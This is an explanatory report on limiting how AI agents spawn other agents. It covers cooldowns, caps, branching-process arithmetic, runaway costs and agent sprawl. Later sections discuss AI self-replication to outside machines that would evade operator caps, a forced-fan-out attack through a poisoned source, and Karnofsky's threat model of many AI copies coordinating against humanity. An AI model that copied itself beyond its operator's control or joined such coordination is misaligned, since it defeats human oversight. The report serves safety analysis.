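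AWS now advises customers against using simple policies or cooldowns. It prefers policies that use a warm-up time, which it explains in *Set the default instance warmup for an Auto Scaling group*. During the warm-up, the autoscaler counts the new servers as part of the group's capacity when deciding how many more to add. In the example, it would count six workers at minute 1 and order no more. If the load rose further to 80 tasks at that moment, it could order another two at once, whereas a cooldown would make it wait. A warm-up prevents duplicate orders without slowing growth that the load requires. This is better for a website but of little use to someone who wants to slow growth itself.

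### Windows, rate limits, backoff and circuit breakers

With a stabilisation window, an autoscaler takes its recent calculations into account instead of pausing after each action. The design proposal for these settings, Kubernetes' *Configurable scale up/down velocity for HPA* (2019), gives an example with two workers and a five-minute window for growth. Minute by minute, the autoscaler calculates that it needs 2, 3, 19, 10, 3 and 4 workers. It uses the smallest number, so it stays at 2. A minute later, the 2 drops out of the window and a 7 enters. The smallest number is now 3, so the autoscaler adds one worker. The brief spike to 19 has no effect, whereas an autoscaler with only a cooldown would have acted on it if its waiting time had ended in that minute.

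The autoscaler reverses the rule for removals and uses the largest number in the window, so it removes workers only if the load has stayed low throughout.

A rate limit restricts the number of actions over a period. One common form is the token bucket, in which each spawn uses up one token and the program adds new tokens at a steady pace until the bucket is full. (These tokens are permits and have nothing to do with the pieces of text that a model reads.) If the bucket starts full,

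most spawns in a period = size of the bucket + tokens added during the period

If a bucket holds five tokens and gains one every five minutes, a run can start five agents at once and 17 within an hour. A five-minute cooldown works like a bucket that holds only one token. The bucket's size sets how large a burst the operator tolerates, and the refill rate sets the pace afterwards.

Exponential backoff increases the wait between attempts after repeated failures. A program that fails to start an agent might try again after 1 second, then 2, then 4, up to some maximum. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, waits between one second and one minute between attempts to read the records of interrupted subagents after a restart, according to its *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*. Backoff prevents a tight loop of retries but does not limit spawns that succeed.

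A circuit breaker stops attempts altogether after a set number of failures. Gas Town, a program that coordinates many coding agents, has one, according to its *Scheduler Architecture*. If the scheduler fails three times to start an agent for a task, it removes the task from the queue, and only a person can put it back.

A breaker can also trip when work piles up. In one version of its documentation, OpenClaw blocks new subagents once 50 finished results are stuck awaiting delivery, until an operator clears enough of them. In another version of the same page, the backlog only triggers a warning, at 25 results. The blocking version is closer to what a safety measure would need, because it can stop agents even when they are succeeding at their tasks.

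### Defaults that favour growth

A "cooldown" setting doesn't always limit growth. KEDA, an add-on for Kubernetes, starts workers in response to events, such as messages arriving in a queue. KEDA's *ScaledObject specification* defines the cooldown period as the time KEDA waits after the last activity before removing all remaining workers. The Kubernetes autoscaler handles growth beyond the first worker.

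| System | Setting | Default | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS EC2 Auto Scaling | Cooldown | 300 seconds | Delays it under simple policies only |
| Kubernetes autoscaler | Stabilisation window | 300 seconds for removals, 0 for additions | None |
| Kubernetes autoscaler | Rate limit on additions | 4 workers or 100%, whichever is more, every 15 seconds | Allows doubling every 15 seconds |
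| KEDA | Cooldown period | 300 seconds | None |

These defaults mostly allow fast growth and slow removal, which suits a website. Someone who wanted to contain a growing group of agents would choose slow growth and fast removal.

A percentage limit also allows exponential growth, while a limit on the number of workers added per period keeps growth linear. Under the Kubernetes defaults, one worker can become 5, then 10, 20 and 40 within a minute if the load requires it. The 2019 proposal compares two other settings. Allowing growth of 900% a minute gives 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 workers in successive minutes, while allowing one new worker every five minutes gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 over a quarter of an hour.

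All these limits require a record of recent actions. In the 2019 design, the autoscaler kept that record in memory, so after a restart it could add workers immediately, even if it had added some just before. This was considered acceptable because restarts were expected to be rare. Storing the time of the last spawn on disk would be safer for a limit meant to restrain agents.

### One clock or many

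A cooldown limits how fast the number of running copies can rise, whereas a cap limits how high it can go. The maximum rate depends mainly on which agents share a cooldown timer.

Suppose the cooldown is five minutes, each spawning action starts one agent, and no agent finishes. The first agent begins at minute 0 and has to wait five minutes before it can spawn. If all agents share one clock, one new agent can start every five minutes. That makes 12 in an hour, or 13 counting the first. If every agent has its own clock, the first two agents can both spawn at minute 10, all four can spawn at minute 15, and the number can double each time. In general, when the elapsed time is a whole number of cooldowns,

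agents under one shared clock = 1 + (time ÷ cooldown)

agents under separate clocks = 2^(time ÷ cooldown)

| Minutes | One shared clock | One clock per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 8 |
| 30 | 7 | 64 |
| 45 | 10 | 512 |
| 60 | 13 | 4,096 |

The cooldown is five minutes in both columns, so its length means little without its scope. Cloud autoscalers face a similar choice of scope. Rackspace's *Auto Scale Cooldowns Work* distinguishes a cooldown for a whole group of servers from one for a single scaling policy. If only the individual policies had cooldowns, five policies could each change the same group within five minutes.

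If each agent has its own cooldown clock, that clock must start when the agent does. If it started only with the agent's first spawn, a new agent could spawn immediately, its child could do the same, and a chain could grow without any waiting. A cooldown also needs a limit on how many agents one action may start. Starting from one agent, a shared five-minute clock allows 13 agents after an hour if each action starts one, but 121 if each action starts ten.

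Agents usually finish at some point, and under a shared clock this keeps the number running from growing forever. Once starts and finishes balance,

running agents = average lifetime of an agent ÷ cooldown

If agents share a five-minute cooldown and each works for 30 minutes, six run at a time. If each works for ten hours, 120 do. A shared cooldown therefore caps the number of agents only if something, such as a timeout, limits how long they run. If each agent has its own cooldown, the number doesn't level off in the 30-minute example, because each agent can start five children before it finishes.

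A cap and a cooldown work well together. A run takes at least 95 minutes to reach a cap of 20 copies if they all share one five-minute cooldown, but it can take as little as 25 minutes if each copy has its own.

### Time to step in, and its price

Slowing growth makes a run safer by giving a person or a monitoring program time to notice the growth and stop it. Suppose an alarm goes off at 16 agents and the person on duty takes 15 minutes to end the run. There are 19 agents by then if they all share a five-minute clock, but there can be 128 if each has its own. If the number can double every 15 seconds, as the Kubernetes defaults allow, it can double 60 times in 15 minutes, and the run will have reached any maximum the operator has set.

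The 15 minutes are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If nobody looks at the alarm for eight hours overnight, even the shared clock lets another 96 agents start. A cooldown also doesn't stop or slow agents that are already running. It is useful to the extent that somebody is watching and can stop the whole run.

A cooldown slows the response when demand has really increased. Suppose the load in the earlier example had risen to 100 tasks a minute, enough to keep ten workers busy. Without a cooldown, the autoscaler would have had ten working by minute 5, but would then have overshot. With a five-minute cooldown counted from each order, it could order two workers at minutes 0, 5 and 10, and the last two would be ready at minute 13.

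The delay can be much worse for agents that divide up a task. If an agent reviews 100 files by giving each one to its own subagent, the last subagent would start 8 hours and 15 minutes after the first. Few users would accept that for a job that might otherwise take ten minutes.

A token bucket eases this conflict. With a bucket of 20 and one new token every five minutes, a job can start up to 20 subagents without delay. A run that keeps spawning gets at most 32 subagents in the first hour and 12 in each hour after that. The operator has to know how many agents an ordinary job needs, but they would also need to know that to choose a sensible cap.

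### Spawn cooldowns in agent frameworks

Agent frameworks rarely offer a spawn cooldown, and most rely on caps. The defaults listed earlier for Claude Code and OpenAI's multi-agent mode are all caps. For its coding agent Codex, OpenAI documents a limit of six open agents, a depth limit of one and a timeout for certain batch jobs. It warns that a greater depth can turn broad instructions to delegate into repeated fan-out. *Agent Pools*, from the smaller project Stoneforge, also offers a cap on concurrent agents. Without that cap, ten ready tasks and ten idle workers result in ten sessions at once.

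Scope also matters for caps, as OpenClaw shows. By default, each session can have five active children and run eight at a time, and agents can nest five levels deep. Because OpenClaw gives every spawning session its own allowance, these limits would permit a tree of 3,905 active subagents, although the machine would probably fail long before that.

GitHub enforces a short delay between spawns. Its Agentic Workflows run AI agents in response to events in a code repository, such as a new bug report. According to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, a workflow waits ten seconds between assigning one agent and the next, and five seconds between starting other workflows. Operators cannot switch these delays off. GitHub says they are meant to prevent bursts and spread the load over time. A ten-second delay gives a person little time to step in, since it still allows about 360 assignments an hour.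 It also applies only between assignments, so a workflow with the default limit of one agent never has to wait.

That default of one limits growth more than the delay does. In GitHub's example, a workflow spawns three agents, each of which spawns three more. With one agent per workflow, the agents form a chain instead of a tree, and their number grows linearly. GitHub also stops issues and comments created by a workflow from triggering further workflows, which prevents the most obvious loop. For sensitive steps, an operator can require a person's approval before one workflow starts another. This gives the person more time than any cooldown, because the next workflow doesn't start until someone agrees.

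GitHub separately limits how often a user can trigger a workflow, for example to five runs an hour. But by default it exempts everyone with permission to change the repository's contents, so the limit mostly affects outsiders.

Gas Town comes closest to a shared cooldown, although its documentation describes the feature as a way to manage capacity. By default, it starts an agent for each assigned task immediately. Once an operator sets a cap, new tasks go into a queue, and the scheduler starts one agent every three minutes. This interval applies to the whole installation and allows 20 automatic starts an hour. If the cap is five and each agent finishes in nine minutes, only three run at a time, so the interval limits the number of agents and the cap is never reached. Gas Town also has a setting that adds a delay between individual spawns to reduce conflicts over database access. The default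 delay is zero.

Other programs adjust the cap during a run. Bernstein, another coordinator of coding agents, starts from a configured maximum, which is seven by default. According to Bernstein's *Adaptive Parallelism*, it lowers the working limit by one when more than 20% of recent tasks have failed, though errors alone cannot push it below three. It raises the limit by one only after the error rate has stayed under 5% for two minutes, and each further increase takes another two minutes, so returning from three to seven takes at least eight minutes. Bernstein also lowers the limit when the processor is overloaded, but its documentation is inconsistent about how far. One page describes halving the limit, while Bernstein's *Orchestrator hardening primitives* describes stopping all spawning until the load drops.

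One reason given for these controls is an error loop that starts a new agent on every pass of the program's main cycle. Slowing down after failures works well in that case, but it would do little about agents that multiply while completing their tasks, because Bernstein can raise the limit when the error rate is low.

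## How spawning runs out of control, and how that differs from self-replication

Agents can multiply without any of them making an error, if each starts, on average, at least one more. Mathematicians call this a branching process, and they first studied it in the nineteenth century to find out why family names die out. The same arithmetic can be used to work out whether a run of agents will end by itself or continue until a limit, an empty account or a person stops it.

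### The average that decides how large a run grows

Let *m* be the average number of agents that each agent starts. The generations below the root agent then have *m*, *m*², *m*³ agents and so on, as in the earlier tree formula, except that these are averages and *m* can be below 1. If it is, each generation is smaller than the last, and the expected total, with the root agent included, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − m)

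| Average started by each agent (*m*) | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No finite value |

A small change in a model's readiness to delegate has a much larger effect near the bottom of this table than at the top. Raising *m* from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of an agent to the average run. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the average number of agents, and raising it to 1 makes the expected number infinite.

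Run sizes also vary widely around the average. Suppose each agent has a 45% chance of starting two others and otherwise starts none, so that *m* is 0.9. In 55% of runs, the root agent is the only agent. A minority of much larger runs brings the average up to 10, and the standard deviation is about 31.

Now suppose the chance of starting two others rises to 60%, which makes *m* 1.2. Many runs still end on their own, because the first few agents happen to work alone. If *q* is the chance that a run dies out, then either the root agent starts nobody, or it starts two agents and both of their lines die out:

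q = 0.4 + 0.6 × q²

The smaller solution, two thirds, is the correct one here, and it is the chance that a run ends by itself. A developer who tried this system three times would have about a 30% chance of seeing all three runs end by themselves, and might well then conclude that the system was safe.

This simple model assumes, not quite accurately, that agents decide independently and that *m* is the same for every task. The agents in a tree often share a model and pass on one another's wording, so a task that leads the root agent to delegate will probably lead its descendants to delegate too. If 99% of tasks have an *m* of 0.5 and 1% have an *m* of 1.1, the average *m* is about 0.51, which suggests runs of about two agents, but one task in a hundred can start a run that keeps growing. Operators can therefore detect this problem better by checking the largest runs than by checking the average.

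### The fork bomb and its process limit

Programmers met this kind of growth long before AI agents. On Unix and related operating systems such as Linux, a running program, or process, can ask the system to make a copy of it, which is called forking. A fork bomb is a program whose copies all keep forking. If their number doubles at each step, one process becomes 1,024 after ten steps and more than a million after twenty, unless the machine runs out of memory first. The number of processes is enough to bring the machine down, even if none of them does anything harmful individually.

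The usual defence against a fork bomb is a limit on how many processes one user may have. When the user reaches it, the operating system refuses the next fork and returns an error. With a limit of 500, a fork bomb that starts as one process and keeps doubling stops growing during its ninth doubling, and other users can carry on working. The operating system enforces the limit from outside the forking program, just as an admission check enforces a limit from outside the agents.

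However, a process limit contains a fork bomb without ending it. The existing processes keep trying to fork, so if an administrator kills them one at a time, the others immediately replace each one. The administrator has to freeze or kill them all together. The user's ordinary programs count towards the same limit, so the user may be unable to start even the command that would end the fork bomb.

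If 20 runaway subagents fill all 20 slots under a cap, new agents for useful work are refused, and stopping one runaway frees a slot that another from the same tree can take. An operator therefore needs a way to stop a whole tree as well as cap it.

### When an autoscaler treats the growth as demand

Adding workers when tasks pile up suits a website, because serving customers faster doesn't multiply them. When the workers are agents that put new tasks on the queue, adding agents can lengthen the queue, which causes the system to add even more agents.

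Suppose each worker takes tasks from a queue, runs an agent on each, and finishes 10 tasks an hour. Each finished task adds two new ones to the queue. The autoscaler adjusts the number of workers to target 10 waiting tasks per worker, up to a maximum of 100 workers. For simplicity, it acts once an hour in this example, and workers start new tasks the hour after those tasks are added.

| Hour | Tasks waiting with 4 fixed workers | Workers with an autoscaler | Tasks waiting with an autoscaler |
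|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4 | 40 |
| 1 | 80 | 8 | 80 |
| 2 | 120 | 16 | 160 |
| 3 | 160 | 32 | 320 |
| 4 | 200 | 64 | 640 |
| 5 | 240 | 100 | 1,280 |
| 6 | 280 | 100 | 2,280 |

With four fixed workers, the queue gets longer, but the system never runs more than 40 agents an hour. The autoscaler raises this limit by adding workers, so the number of agents doubles every hour until the system reaches its maximum of 1,000 an hour. It stays there because the queue never shrinks enough for the autoscaler to remove workers.

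The growth comes from each finished task adding two new ones on average (*m* = 2), not from the autoscaler. If each finished task added only half a new task on average, the extra workers would clear the queue sooner and the autoscaler would shut them down. The load figure can't distinguish these two cases, so the operator needs a record of which task created which.

### What makes agents start too many others

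Delegation ends by itself when every subtask is smaller than the task it came from. Suppose an agent that receives more than 10 files splits them in half and gives each half to a subagent. A job of 80 files then produces 2 subagents with 40 files each, 4 with 20 and 8 with 10. The last eight do the work themselves, so the total is 14 subagents. If an agent instead passes on an instruction such as "look into the payment problems", its subagent has much the same job as the agent did and the same reason to delegate it.

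In Claude's research feature, a lead agent sends subagents to search in parallel. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that early versions spawned 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and had agents distracting one another with updates. Vague instructions also led subagents to duplicate work. In one example, after a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others did the same work on supply chains in 2025.

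Anthropic dealt with these errors mainly through prompts. It told the lead agent to use one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, 2 to 4 subagents for a direct comparison, and more than 10 only for complex research. It also had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format and clear boundaries.

The 50 subagents are the best-known example of an AI system spawning far too many agents, but they are weak evidence of runaway growth. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened. In the design it describes, the lead agent creates the subagents, so all 50 would belong to one generation, with no subagent starting others. The number could still keep rising, because the lead agent decides after each round whether it needs more research and can then create more subagents. A lead agent looking for a source that doesn't exist might keep creating them indefinitely.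 Agents seem to have started passing the same task from one to another later, in Claude Code, which Anthropic changed in July 2026 to make agents less likely to delegate their entire task.

Retries can also trigger runaway spawning. A program that coordinates agents often cannot tell a slow agent from a dead one. If it waits for a fixed time and then starts a replacement without stopping the original, both may run, and both may start subagents. Suppose *m* is 0.85, which gives about 7 agents per run. If 10% of agents exceed the time limit and each gets a replacement, *m* becomes 0.95 and the expected total rises to 20. The additional agents can slow the servers, causing more agents to exceed the limit, and if 15% do, *m* reaches 1.

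Retries also multiply from one level to the next. If agents at three successive levels each make three attempts at a task, a persistent fault at the lowest level can produce 27 agents for one piece of work.

It is safer to start a replacement only after the first agent has ended. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. The parent pauses until its child returns a result and tries again only if that result is a failure, up to a fixed number of attempts. However, the parent may wait a long time. According to the paper, when the system splits a task in the wrong place, a subagent can be left waiting for information that never comes.

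What agents read can also cause growth. According to SC Media, the security company Forcepoint simulated a research assistant that consulted a source prepared by an attacker. Each lookup returned an inflated list of related topics, and the assistant had been instructed to investigate related topics. Without limits, it made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker for excessive fan-out, it made one call at a simulated cost of 2 cents.

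If a source offers five new topics per lookup and the agent follows them all, the branching process has an *m* of 5. An ordinary website also links to other pages, but its links soon lead back to pages the agent has read or away from the question. The poisoned source never runs out of new topics that look relevant.

The researchers chose 500 as the stopping point, so the figure doesn't show how far such a run would go. They also set the price of 2 cents a call and used a simulated lookup in place of a live website. Forcepoint told SC Media that it had not yet seen a real case. An agent that limits stop after a single call avoids the attack but does hardly any research, and it is unclear how often the same limits would stop an agent using legitimate sources.

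Costs can grow out of control without an attacker. *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high*, a TechRadar article on Forcepoint's research, also lists badly configured automation and long sessions as causes. Long sessions get expensive because an agent processes its accumulated context again at each turn. OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks, gives an example in which the cost of a turn rises from about a tenth of a cent to 50 cents by the hundredth turn. If the cost rises evenly, a single agent spends about $25 over those 100 turns.

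### Many calls by one agent are better documented

One agent made the 500 calls in Forcepoint's simulation. If the assistant had given each new topic to a subagent, the same source could have caused runaway spawning, but Forcepoint did not test that. A limit on the number of agents would not stop a single agent in a loop, which can still do a lot of damage.

An agent that a financial company used for its accounts entered a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions, with no attacker involved. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes the case, citing *AI risk and resilience* (2026) by Mandiant, Google's security company.

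Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, says the incident began when the agent was reconciling anomalies in a ledger. It met a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed, and it kept trying to correct the problem. The agent also had permission to write to the company's billing databases, which Churchill believes is how a loop could disturb live transactions. His firm runs agents itself and uses the kind of spending limit he argues for, so he has an interest in this diagnosis, though the basic figures match those in Help Net Security.

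The agent made more than four calls a second at an average of a little over $3 each. As far as these accounts show, it started no other agents, so even a concurrency cap of one would not have stopped it, nor would any depth limit or cap on the total number of agents. Only a limit on calls or spending could have, and a monthly budget alert would probably have come too late.

Documented cases in which the agents themselves multiplied out of control are much harder to find. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection of failures that Cyera, a security vendor, compiled, lists 137 incidents in which agents did real damage. It classes runaway bills as financial harm, along with losses by trading agents. That category has 19 incidents according to the text and 10 according to the chart, both far below the 65 or more cases of deleted data and code. The category also doesn't separate cases of one agent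 making too many calls from cases of too many agents.

Developers' precautions show that they expect runaway spawning. Anthropic temporarily capped subagents at 200 per session, but described no particular runaway loop in its release notes. Yuan and colleagues allowed at most four agents and one level of subagents in their main experiments to prevent "unbounded agent proliferation". They also report no case of it.

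Several things could explain the lack of reported cases. The products with the most users come with limits, and Claude Code's subagents could not start their own subagents until June 2026. Companies have little reason to publish such failures. Some cases may also sit unnoticed among the large bills, since an invoice that lists tokens doesn't show how many agents used them. The absence of reports is therefore only modest evidence that runaway spawning is rare. Nobody has published data on how often real trees of agents grow far beyond what their task needed, which would settle the question.

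Spawning more agents may bring little benefit. Yuan and colleagues varied the limits on agents and levels in their system, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On a benchmark of everyday tasks, the score fell from 71.8 with at most four agents and one level to 56.8 with at most six agents and three levels, while the text the agents read doubled from 185 million to 371 million tokens. On a research benchmark, the score fell from 55.2 to 49.1 and the text read rose from 2.7 billion to 6.6 billion tokens. They suggest that beyond a certain point another agent adds more coordination than problem-solving. Six agents are few, however, and the result may not apply to jobs that divide cleanly into hundreds of parts.

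### Agent sprawl

A company can also accumulate far more agents than it can track because its employees keep deploying them, which IBM calls agent sprawl. For example, marketing might build an agent to summarise customer comments, and support might build a similar one a month later, with neither department knowing about the other's. Nobody retires the agents whose projects have ended, so they may continue to cost money and hold permissions.

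In a sprawl, the IT department may have approved every agent, but the company doesn't coordinate them and usually has no list of them. This differs from shadow AI, which is the use of tools that the employer has not authorised. According to IBM's research, only 18% of organisations keep a current and complete inventory of their agents. IBM also cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028, and a survey by the software company Salesforce in which the average organisation uses about 12. The two figures cover different companies and years, and probably use different definitions of one agent. IBM sells software for managing AI, so it has a reason to present the problem as large.

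A cap in an agent program does little to limit sprawl. If 300 teams each run four agents, the company has 1,200, but no team exceeds a cap of 20, or even 10. Enforcing a company-wide cap would require an inventory of agents, which most companies lack. IBM recommends starting with a continuous search for active agents and a central record of each one's owner, purpose and access to data. Gartner warns that simply blocking agents tempts employees to use unauthorised tools, which are even harder to count.

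Sprawl can turn into runaway growth when agents from different teams react to one another. If a sales agent's message makes a support agent open two tickets, and each ticket prompts the sales agent to start work again, the loop runs through both departments. Each team sees only its own half of the loop and may take the rising load to be demand from the other team.

### Copies on other people's machines

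Self-replication means that a model copies its weights or its agent program to machines that its operator does not control and runs there. Breaking into an outside system, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, counts as self-replication only if a copy then runs on that system.

A program with no intelligence caused the classic accident of this kind. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another over a network. A common estimate is that it reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991) found that dealing with the worm had cost the affected sites between $200 and more than $53,000 each.

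The Morris worm was designed to limit how many copies ran on each computer. Before installing itself, it checked whether a copy was already running there, and if so, it normally did not add another. Robert Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by making their computers falsely report a running copy, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He underestimated how often the copies would run this check, and they accumulated until many computers slowed down or crashed.

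In the branching model, one exception in seven was too many. A copy that contacts 70 computers that already have the worm adds 10 more copies among them. Once each copy makes more than seven such contacts in its lifetime, *m* is above 1, even if no uninfected computer remains. Morris expected copies to disappear when people shut down their computers, but this typically happened only every week or two, which gave each copy time to make far too many contacts. His check was part of the worm itself, unlike the limit on a fork bomb, so it restrained the worm only as far as he had wanted it to.

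In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, tested whether five AI models could do the steps that self-replication requires. They used 86 tasks in 20 groups, each covering one component of self-replication. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 groups, and in 9 when only the hardest versions of the tasks counted. *RepliBench* concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

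Those rates count a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time on a single attempt passes the 50% mark. How much this matters depends on whether a model could fail nine times unnoticed. A model that succeeds on the components also may not be able to carry out all of them in sequence, because one failed step can end the attempt.

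The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found higher success rates on its self-replication tests, rising from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, and judged an attempt unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions. The upward trend is more informative than the 2025 rate itself, because the tests took place in controlled settings that leave out many of the obstacles a model would face outside them.

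An earlier study by Pan and colleagues at Fudan University, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), came to a more dramatic conclusion. It reported that two models with openly available weights made a working, separate copy of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. But the researchers had asked for the copies and provided the environment they ran in. The trials show that the models could copy themselves, which is only one part of getting onto someone else's machine and staying there.

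All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the models of autumn 2026 would probably succeed more often. Even with a high success rate, copies would spread without end only if each one produced more than one further copy, on average, before someone found it and shut it down. If one attempt in eight succeeded, a copy would need more than eight attempts in its lifetime, so quick detection could keep this average, *m*, below 1 even for a capable model.

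A cap in the operator's software stops runaway spawning because every new agent has to pass the admission check. A copy that starts on an outside machine skips that check and isn't counted, so the cap cannot stop self-replication. The operator's screen could correctly show 20 agents under a cap of 20 while others ran elsewhere.

Who else could limit those copies depends on what the model has copied. If it has copied only the agent program, the copy must send requests to a server that holds the weights, and the company running that server can refuse the requests or close the account. If it has also copied the weights, the copy can run without the original company, and only those who control the outside machines, or their networks or power supply, can stop it.

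## Why the number matters: what more copies can do

An operator who caps agents to protect a laptop or a budget doesn't have to believe that any of them is dangerous. The argument that a cap also makes AI safer needs more than that. In full, it goes:

1. More copies of an AI can do more than fewer copies, and this includes harm.
2. People's capacity to supervise copies does not grow in step with their number.
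3. Copies of one model share its faults, so they can go wrong together.
4. Operators can enforce a limit on the number of copies, and the number tracks the danger closely enough to make the limit worthwhile.

Therefore, operators should run only as many copies as people can supervise.

The other premises depend on the first, because if extra copies could do nothing more, it would hardly matter that nobody was watching them. Premise 1 leaves open how much each copy adds, and the size of a useful cap depends on this. If 10 copies can do nearly everything that 10,000 can, a cap of 1,000 gives almost no protection.

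### Karnofsky's estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an early version of premise 1 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. Writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had worried about AI far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky argued that AIs with merely human abilities could also overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they acted together.

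He estimated their number from the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. A company that has just trained a model still has the computers it used, and it can run copies on them:

copies running for a year = operations used in training ÷ operations one copy needs in a year

Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ arithmetic operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations a second for each copy. The computing power used in training could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population. He expected the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could find ways to run more copies on the same machines.

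The two figures come from his reading of a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI might need. He also assumed that such AI would arrive around 2036 as a single system able to do any work a person can do remotely. The result depends heavily on the inputs. If each copy needed ten times as many operations a second, there would be 30 million copies. The calculation also leaves out the server memory each conversation needs, which could lower the number further.

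Comparing the copies to a human workforce also assumes that they would all find something useful to do. A country that gained 300 million remote workers in a year would probably struggle to employ most of them at first. Karnofsky's estimate concerns what many copies could do if they tried to act against people. He asked readers to suppose that the AIs would coordinate to do this, and left the question of whether they would to other posts.

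Karnofsky himself doubted that keeping the number low would remove the danger. He argued that if people ran few AIs and left most computing power free, a single AI that escaped control could acquire some of that power and multiply with little competition. He thought this might in many ways be more dangerous than a world already full of AIs. So he accepted premise 1 but not the conclusion, at least where the limit covers AIs but leaves the hardware available to anyone who can pay.

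### Speed on work that divides

More copies of an agent could finish work sooner, solve a problem that one agent could never solve, or have more influence over an institution that counts participants. Speed can be dangerous in itself, because an attack that takes an hour leaves defenders less time to respond than one that takes a week.

The number of copies matters most clearly when the jobs are independent. If 10,000 agents each check different files, they can check about 10,000 times as many as one agent in the same time, provided the servers have enough capacity. Harm that consists of many separate acts grows in the same way. For example, a scam that sends each target a different message can reach twice as many people with twice as many agents.

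A single large job is different, because some of it usually has to happen in order. Suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours, and 5 of those hours go on making a plan at the start and combining the results at the end. Other agents can share the remaining 95 hours, but they cannot shorten the 5. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out this limit in 1967, and it has become known as Amdahl's law. If *s* is the share of the work that cannot be divided and *n* is the number of agents,

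speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

With 10 agents, the job takes 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 hours, so it runs about 7 times as fast. With 100 agents, it takes just under 6 hours, and with 10,000, 5 hours and about half a minute. However many agents join, the job can never run more than 20 times as fast, because the 5 hours always remain.

Capping this job at 100 copies instead of 10,000 adds less than an hour. An operator doing useful work can therefore keep the number low without losing much, but if the job is an attack, defenders gain less than an hour from the cap.

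Amdahl's law leaves out the time agents spend exchanging messages and fixing one another's mistakes. Economists who study human teams use a different formula, in which *n* workers together do the work of *n* to the power λ workers on their own. A λ of 1 means adding workers doesn't make each one less productive. According to Understanding AI, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates a λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to the figures for people. The table compares his range with the example above.

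| Agents | Speed-up if 5% cannot be divided | Speed-up at λ = 0.5 | Speed-up at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 32 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 100 | 631 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 2.5 at 100 agents and more than 30 at 10,000, because Amdahl's law caps the speedup and the other formula doesn't. Experiments with up to 100 agents may therefore not show which formula describes a much larger group. Finishing sooner also takes more total work. At a λ of 0.5, 100 agents finish in a tenth of the time one agent needs, but their combined working hours are ten times as many.

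The best measurement of how extra copies affect speed comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic compared a single agent with groups of 10, 30 and 100. In two hours, the group of 100 did far better than the groups of 10 and 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. Going from 1 agent to 10 improved results much more than adding further agents did. Capping such a task at 10 agents would therefore delay the result more than change it.

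### Problems that one agent cannot solve

To tell whether a group can do something that one agent can't, a researcher has to give the single agent as much working time as the whole group had. Otherwise, the group may succeed only because it had more tries. If an agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 100 independent agents solves it is 63%. One agent that makes 100 independent attempts has the same chance but takes longer. If the model can't solve the problem at all, 100 copies working separately can't either.

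The tests in *When to Use Subagents* show that extra agents can lower scores, as the previous section explained, but they also show where a few extra agents help. Yuan and colleagues treat a task as a network of steps, with a link wherever one step needs the result of another. If removing one link would split the network in two, their system can give one part to a new agent. They compared this system with a single agent and three other multi-agent systems, all running on the same agent software.

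On coding tasks, the single agent generally did as well as the groups or better. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, it solved 76.7% of a set of command-line tasks, against 75.5% for Yuan and colleagues' own system and between 67.5% and 71.5% for the other three. They explain this by the structure of the work, since code contains few places where a task splits cleanly. On research reports and everyday tasks, their system scored higher than the single agent, and the size of the group mattered:

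| Most agents allowed | Score on everyday tasks | Score on research reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 69.3 | 55.0 |
| 4 | 71.8 | 55.2 |
| 5 | 67.3 | 52.9 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 53.7 |

(These scores are for one level of subagents.)

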